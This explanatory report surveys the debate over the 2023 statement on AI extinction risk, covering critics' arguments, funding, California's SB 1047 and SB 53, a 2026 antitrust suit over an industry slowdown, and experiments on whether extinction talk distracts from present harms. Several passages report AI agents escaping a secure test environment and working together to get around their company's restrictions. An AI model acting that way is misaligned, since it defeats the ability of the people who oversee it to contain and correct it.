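Émile Torres, a philosopher, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, blamed a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes the movements' shared vision as a future in which people redesign themselves, colonise space and create trillions of digital beings. In that vision, artificial general intelligence would make this future possible, but a badly designed system could prevent it forever.

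Torres argued that people with this worldview do not mean what most readers mean by "extinction". The article distinguishes three kinds:

- Terminal extinction happens when the human species dies out forever.
- Final extinction happens when the species dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens when humans have successors that lack something essential, such as consciousness.

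If genetically engineered "posthumans" gradually replaced ordinary people, this would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. Torres thinks many TESCREAL believers would welcome that outcome, and therefore told readers who value the human species to be wary of the statement.

The distinction matters less for the statement than Torres suggests. Torres's account of normative extinction implies that ordinary readers and TESCREAL believers would both call it a catastrophe if an AI killed everyone and then made paperclips forever. They might well disagree about the remedy. Someone who thinks humanity needs artificial general intelligence to fulfil its potential will want companies to build it carefully, while someone without that belief may not want them to build it at all. The word "mitigating" covers both positions. Torres also conceded that not every signatory held the TESCREAL ideology.

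The argument about money is better documented. Torres wrote that at least 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funding came from the TESCREAL community. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz complained at the time that the Center's funding was opaque, and the Center did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded it. Politico later identified Open Philanthropy as a major donor. This funding helps explain how a small organisation could run the campaign, but not why hundreds of professors with no connection to the donors signed.

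In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and found that much of their money came from a few donors linked to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

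An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks of AI and also wanted its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people's fears were about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concern. He added that rich people's belief in a serious risk does not make it less serious.

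Sacks had evidence that donors spent the money, but not that it changed opinion. The gap between China and the United States could have many causes, and YouGov found that in the 18 months after the statement, Americans became less concerned about AI ending humanity. Torres and Sacks also disagreed about whom the donors were helping. Torres thought talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI companies were already causing, whereas Sacks thought it held the companies back.

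### Two theories of regulatory capture

In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In remarks reported by Business Insider, he said lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. He was particularly worried about licensing, which he thought would crush innovation.

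The mechanism he feared is familiar from other industries. Suppose a licence to build AI models costs $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and security. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but the whole budget of a start-up that has raised $10 million. Open-source developers face a further problem, because they cannot promise a regulator that nobody will misuse a model they have given away.

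Ng said he could not read the mind of Altman, whom he once taught at Stanford. Geoffrey Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. This defends Hinton well, but Ng's complaint was about companies. The signatures partly fit Ng's theory. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed, while Meta gave its models away and its leaders did not sign. But according to Wong, the leader of Stability AI, a company known for open models, also signed.

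Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told Wong she suspected that calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would shape the agency and weaken its powers. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, thought that such an agency would take decades to establish, leaving the companies largely unregulated in the meantime. Wong cited the precedent of Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation".

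Ng's theory predicts that the companies would support strict rules, since those would hurt their rivals more, while Whittaker's predicts that they would welcome regulation in general but resist specific rules. Their behaviour since May 2023 helps decide between the two theories.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 22 May 2023, eight days before the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published a proposal for governing superintelligence. They thought the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies used the resulting systems. They wanted to exempt models below a high threshold, including open-source ones, from licences and audits. They judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies.

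This exemption counts against Ng's theory, because it would have protected most small developers. But it supports a complaint by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with "a qualifier" that exempted everything the company was already selling.

Meanwhile, European officials were writing rules for products on sale. That same week, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if the AI Act proved too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave. In June, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. The paper argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI had been trying to limit the law's reach well before its chief executive warned of extinction.

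Altman also changed his position on the licences he had recommended to the Senate in May 2023. Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". Cruz's question was leading, but a licence is a form of advance approval, and Altman did not defend his earlier proposal.

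### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the organisers of the statement backed a bill that tested their supporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's political arm, was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced that February. In California, a bill's sponsors help to develop and promote it. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) described the bill shortly before its final vote.

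The bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down in an emergency, hire outside auditors, and report safety incidents. It defined catastrophic harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wiener and two of the sponsors told Lovely that they were much more concerned with disasters of that size than with human extinction.

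| Person or company | Signed the 2023 statement? | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell | Yes | Supported it |
| Anthropic | Yes, its chief executive | Asked for major changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| OpenAI | Yes, its chief executive | Opposed it and asked for federal rules |
| Google | Yes, the head of Google DeepMind | Opposed it |
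| Microsoft | Yes, its chief technology officer | Officially neutral, but preferred a national law |
| Meta | No leader signed | Opposed it |

Anthropic mainly objected to penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The state's attorney general would no longer be able to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a disaster happened. Anthropic gave the bill its cautious approval only after these changes.

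OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and that the federal government should deal with them. This is a reasonable view, but Congress had passed no law to do this, and Republicans were already promising to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Many of the companies' own staff disagreed, and in September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

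The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest against Wiener's bill, claiming to be defending small companies. Lovely thought this absurd, since a start-up that can spend $100 million on training one model can afford a safety plan. Yann LeCun of Meta argued more convincingly that Meta would be fine but that start-ups depended on free models from large companies, which might stop releasing them if they became responsible for other people's changes. Wiener partly addressed this concern by amending the bill so that developers would not need to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

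Critics also questioned the motives of Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. He had helped found Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have won business from the bill's new audits. He gave up his stake and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. No one can say how much the companies' lobbying affected his decision. But OpenAI and Google had opposed a bill that placed duties on them and spared small competitors, which is not what Ng's theory predicts.

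### The narrower law

Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The law requires large developers of frontier AI to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish information about the risks of new models and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

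SB 53 does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company big enough to face it. The leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to abandon or ignore their own promises.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. The bill is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024, when it wanted developers to write their own plans.

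The companies' responses to the two bills support Whittaker's suspicion much better than Ng's. OpenAI and Google accepted the general idea of regulation but fought the first detailed attempt at it. Anthropic was a partial exception. It gave qualified support to SB 1047, the stronger bill, and backed SB 53, but it too worked to weaken SB 1047. The company heads' signatures on the statement were a poor guide to which laws their companies would accept, though this does not show that they were insincere when they signed.

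### Calls to slow down, and a lawsuit

By 2026 some of the same companies were talking about slowing down. In June Anthropic published a report on AI that designs its own successors. The company thought slowing development would probably be good if possible, but could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode dismissed this as "zero calorie fantasy fluff" and said the company had no intention of pausing.

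In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down together. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, all responded in agreement that day.

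Six days later, four people who paid for chatbot subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported their argument that the leaders' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

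The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts have long protected companies that lobby together, even when the resulting rules would reduce competition. The plaintiffs complain that the companies were setting the limits themselves. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

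An agreement to slow down could benefit the companies, because training new models is extremely expensive and if all four spent less, none would fall behind the others. But a company that sincerely feared the technology and felt trapped in a race would ask for the same agreement, so the proposal alone is not enough to establish the motive. Companies that want to cheat their customers do not usually invite official scrutiny, whereas Amodei made his proposal in public and asked the government to mediate the talks, or at least to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some conversations about safety.

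The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman as replying that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin. Companies can also stop work without an agreement. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

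## The charge that extinction talk is speculative and displaces present harms

The signers' motives cannot settle whether AI extinction risk belonged beside pandemics and nuclear war, because a company can have selfish reasons for giving a true warning. Many critics thought it did not belong there, because the danger was too speculative. Many also thought the warning did harm by drawing attention away from damage AI was already causing. Critics often made both charges at once, but either could be true without the other. Discussing a real risk could still draw attention away from present harms, and discussing a far-fetched one might not.

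### Too speculative to rank with nuclear war

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the statement on the day it came out with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that some future system would wipe out humanity, but they thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that the pandemic was not over, that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change, which the statement left out, had probably already turned catastrophic.

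They then argued that if the signers believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signers believed instead that runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unpredictable scientific advance, the critics argued, they should give more weight to harms that people could reduce now.

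This leaves out a third position, that the danger may be ten years away and preparing for it may take that long. Few people think governments should wait for an outbreak before making pandemic preparation a priority.

Lazar and colleagues also objected to the words "from AI", which they took to mean an autonomous rogue system. They expected that a "rogue human" with AI would cause the same harm much sooner, and feared that rules against rogue systems would give the companies more power. Signers could accept the point about rogue humans, since the statement does not specify a cause. Brauner and Mindermann (2023) set out a fuller case for extreme risks five months after the statement, and listed malicious use and large-scale social harms along with loss of control.

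Yann LeCun of Meta was more dismissive. He wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist, and that discussing how to make it safe was premature until someone had a design for even dog-level intelligence. He did expect human-level AI eventually, but said in a public debate with Bengio that "if it's dangerous, we won't build it."

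Dan Hendrycks did not dispute that existing systems were too weak to be a threat. He told the Associated Press that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and that he wanted to deal with the risks before they caused a catastrophe. He compared the signers to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison is a little generous, because nobody can calculate the danger of losing control of AI the way physicists could, by 1939, estimate the energy a chain reaction would release.

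LeCun's other argument depends on how companies behave, and Brauner and Mindermann were less confident about that than he was. They observed that companies were already moving towards general systems that could act and pursue goals on their own. The AI company employees who complained in July 2026 that companies were under pressure not to slow down alone were in effect contradicting LeCun, because a company can build something dangerous if it expects a rival to build it first.

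### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The philosopher Huw Price thought the burden of proof lay with the critics. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) stated a rule of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

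Price suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in every 10 million flights. He treated this rate as an upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody. An estimate of only a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI is 10,000 times higher than that limit.

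Price concluded that the burden of proof is uneven, because a critic who wants governments to set the risk aside has to be extremely confident that it is negligible, while someone who wants them to take it seriously needs only a plausible case. He recognised that this rule could lead to absurd results, since anyone could demand action by inventing a terrible enough disaster. He proposed relying on experts to avoid this, and pointed out that leading AI scientists were giving probabilities far from tiny.

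In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argued that experts' estimates of the probability of an unprecedented event are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which people can check by tossing the coin many times. They objected that multiplying such a guess by an almost infinite number of future lives makes extinction outweigh everything else, including the rights of people alive today.

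This is a good objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It is weaker against the statement, which does not mention future generations. Even a small chance of killing the eight billion people alive today matters. Price's answer to the complaint about guesswork also seems right, since officials facing a new danger have to rely on imprecise estimates even if they decide to do nothing.

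But Price's rule shows only that the risk deserves serious attention, not how much a government should spend or whether AI belongs in the same class as nuclear war. Müller and Spielkamp also identified a weakness in how people apply such rules. People who rank risks by number may overlook a route to disaster that is long and hard to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to their survival.

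### What AI progress did to the argument

Some of the scepticism of 2023 rested on what AI could not yet do, and that part now looks weak. An essay republished by The Wire Science argued that there was "no obvious path" from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every effort to contain it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the incidents that Sanders and Casar cited in September 2026, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions.

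The agents had defeated a serious effort to contain them, though not every effort, since OpenAI eventually noticed what they were doing. David Krueger told O'Brien in 2023 that an AI could be dangerous without being self-aware or setting its own goals. An agent that breaks out of a test environment to finish a task fits his description better than it fits the essay's picture of a hostile machine.

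Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cited evidence that AI improvement had slowed as one reason to deal with more urgent harms first. Progress did not slow, and nine months later Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

It is harder to judge whether Lazar and colleagues were right to expect that runaway AI would need a major scientific advance. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from enlarging the same kind of model and training it to reason and act. Critics can still reply that breaking out of a test environment is very far from defeating humanity, which might require a breakthrough. The incidents make loss of control less speculative, but nobody can derive a probability of extinction from them.

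Other arguments never depended on AI being weak, and the warnings about rogue humans and concentrated power become more pressing as systems become more capable. Arvind Narayanan later developed his position with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to catastrophes. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Price's rule does not answer this objection, because it considers the harm from ignoring a real danger but largely leaves out the harm from a bad remedy.

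### The case that attention is limited

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Price, its editors called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. That month a critic at Human Rights Watch also said that scientists should concentrate on known risks.

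In October the organisation joined 86 other groups in writing to Congress. In their letter, printed in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023), the groups insisted that AI's risks "are not theoretical". They described hiring software that shut out disabled applicants, errors that kept people from public benefits, and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition matches, mostly of Black Americans. They welcomed the "intense attention" Congress was giving AI and wanted to make sure that some of it went to these cases, but they did not accuse anyone of distraction.

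More than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an angrier letter on 30 October. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers among the signatories. They called the Bletchley summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies now trying to shape the rules. They wrote that for millions of people, harm from AI meant losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

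The signatories objected to which risks the summit covered and to who could attend. The objection about attendance would still apply if the risk of extinction were large. Unions and human rights groups had few seats while the companies had several, and even a summit devoted entirely to extinction could have invited more of these groups.

Few critics explained how one concern would displace another. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Lajoie, Sridhar and two other AI researchers, tried to. It argued that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a prominent warning can pull a whole society towards one subject. An essay in Undark added that the signatories seemed to concede the point by using the word "priority", which implies that other things must wait.

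Hendrycks had answered the charge on the day of the release, saying that societies can manage several risks at once and that it was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" In August 2023 Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped construct the statement, argued in TIME that the same measures could often reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. Independent audits, for example, had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and might later catch a system that was evading human control.

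Their example is persuasive, but Hendrycks's reply shows only that a society *can* handle both, not that governments did so after May 2023. Müller and Spielkamp doubted that they would, because longtermists treat extinction as categorically more important than anything else. They cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, but this is evidence of displacement only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

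Executives at AI companies made the charge as well as campaigners. In November 2023 Nick Clegg of Meta warned that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called the extinction debate an absurd use of people's time. Companies that want to avoid strict rules on future models have their own reason to keep the debate on present harms.

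### What happened to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about harms that AI causes now. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

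Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

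The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. "Significant" means the result passed the usual statistical test after correction for testing many hypotheses. A dash means the paper does not report the comparison.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
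| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had also distracted people from immediate harm, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall, though it included no British participants. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

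Participants in every group of the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This fits the polls in which few people ranked AI extinction among their main political concerns.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and months of coverage might affect people differently. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper editor or a minister has to choose among them.

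Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from their own tests of campaign messages, that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health do more to raise concern. If they are right, extinction talk is too weak to distract people from present harms, but it may also be a poor way to build pressure for any AI law.

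### Officials' time, summit agendas and budgets

Voters can worry about extinction without worrying any less about biased software, but parliaments have limited days for debate and summits have limited sessions. Officials could therefore move their time from one subject to the other even if public concern about both stayed the same.

Extinction talk can also increase the total time officials spend on AI. Suppose a minister spends 10 hours a month on AI, all of it on present harms such as biased software. After a frightening warning, she spends 20 hours, 8 of them on extinction. Present harms now get 12 hours instead of 10, even though their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. The extra time comes from some other subject, perhaps fisheries. If her AI time had been fixed at 10 hours, the same 60% share would have left only 6 hours for present harms.

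In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked in several places for signs that talk of extinction was displacing concern about present harms. He said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He found that Google search interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics was higher after the spring of 2023 than before. Prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker also seemed to be gaining Twitter followers faster.

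Grunewald also used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. A rise of that size would move a subject from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. He admitted that the model left out other likely causes.

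Work on present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

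These figures rule out a sudden collapse, but not a smaller loss. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a drop in funding could have come later. ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally, and critics of the industry might have gained even more followers and money had nobody mentioned extinction. Grunewald himself called each piece of evidence weak and concluded that people should argue about the size of the risks instead. Bristow and colleagues likewise trace much of the dispute over resources to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

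The Bletchley summit provides the best evidence of displacement. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which left democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality to the fourth. In a statement on the first day, civil society delegates asked governments to prioritize rules on well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Post-Summit civil society communique*, 2023).

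The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses. This is a reasonable way to plan one meeting if the other bodies do the work. Critics also organised around the summit. The AI Fringe, a week of events in London and elsewhere in Britain, included groups and subjects that the official programme left out.

Amnesty was more worried about the summit's lasting effects. In PoliticsHome, it wrote that it feared the new AI Safety Institute would copy the summit's narrow focus and neglect human rights. The institute did concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its £100 million had not come from a programme on discrimination or workers' rights. The government's original plan to adopt more AI lost out most clearly.

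There is less sign of displacement in Washington. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", but Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave far more space to fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs than to loss of control. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms could shift resources and "legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Her praise carries some weight because it did not help her argument.

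In Congress, only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. The only law that either side won there bans publishing intimate images without consent, a present harm, but this one narrow law is far less than the 87 groups had asked for.

Later summits offer a rough test of whether extinction talk displaces present harms. If it had been the main obstacle to addressing those harms, they should have moved up the agenda once governments lost interest in extinction. The Wire complained that "existential doomsday narratives" had dominated the British and South Korean summits, but it also criticized the 2025 Paris summit, where it said governments made AI sovereignty, their wish to control their own AI, a central theme and still paid too little attention to the people AI was harming.
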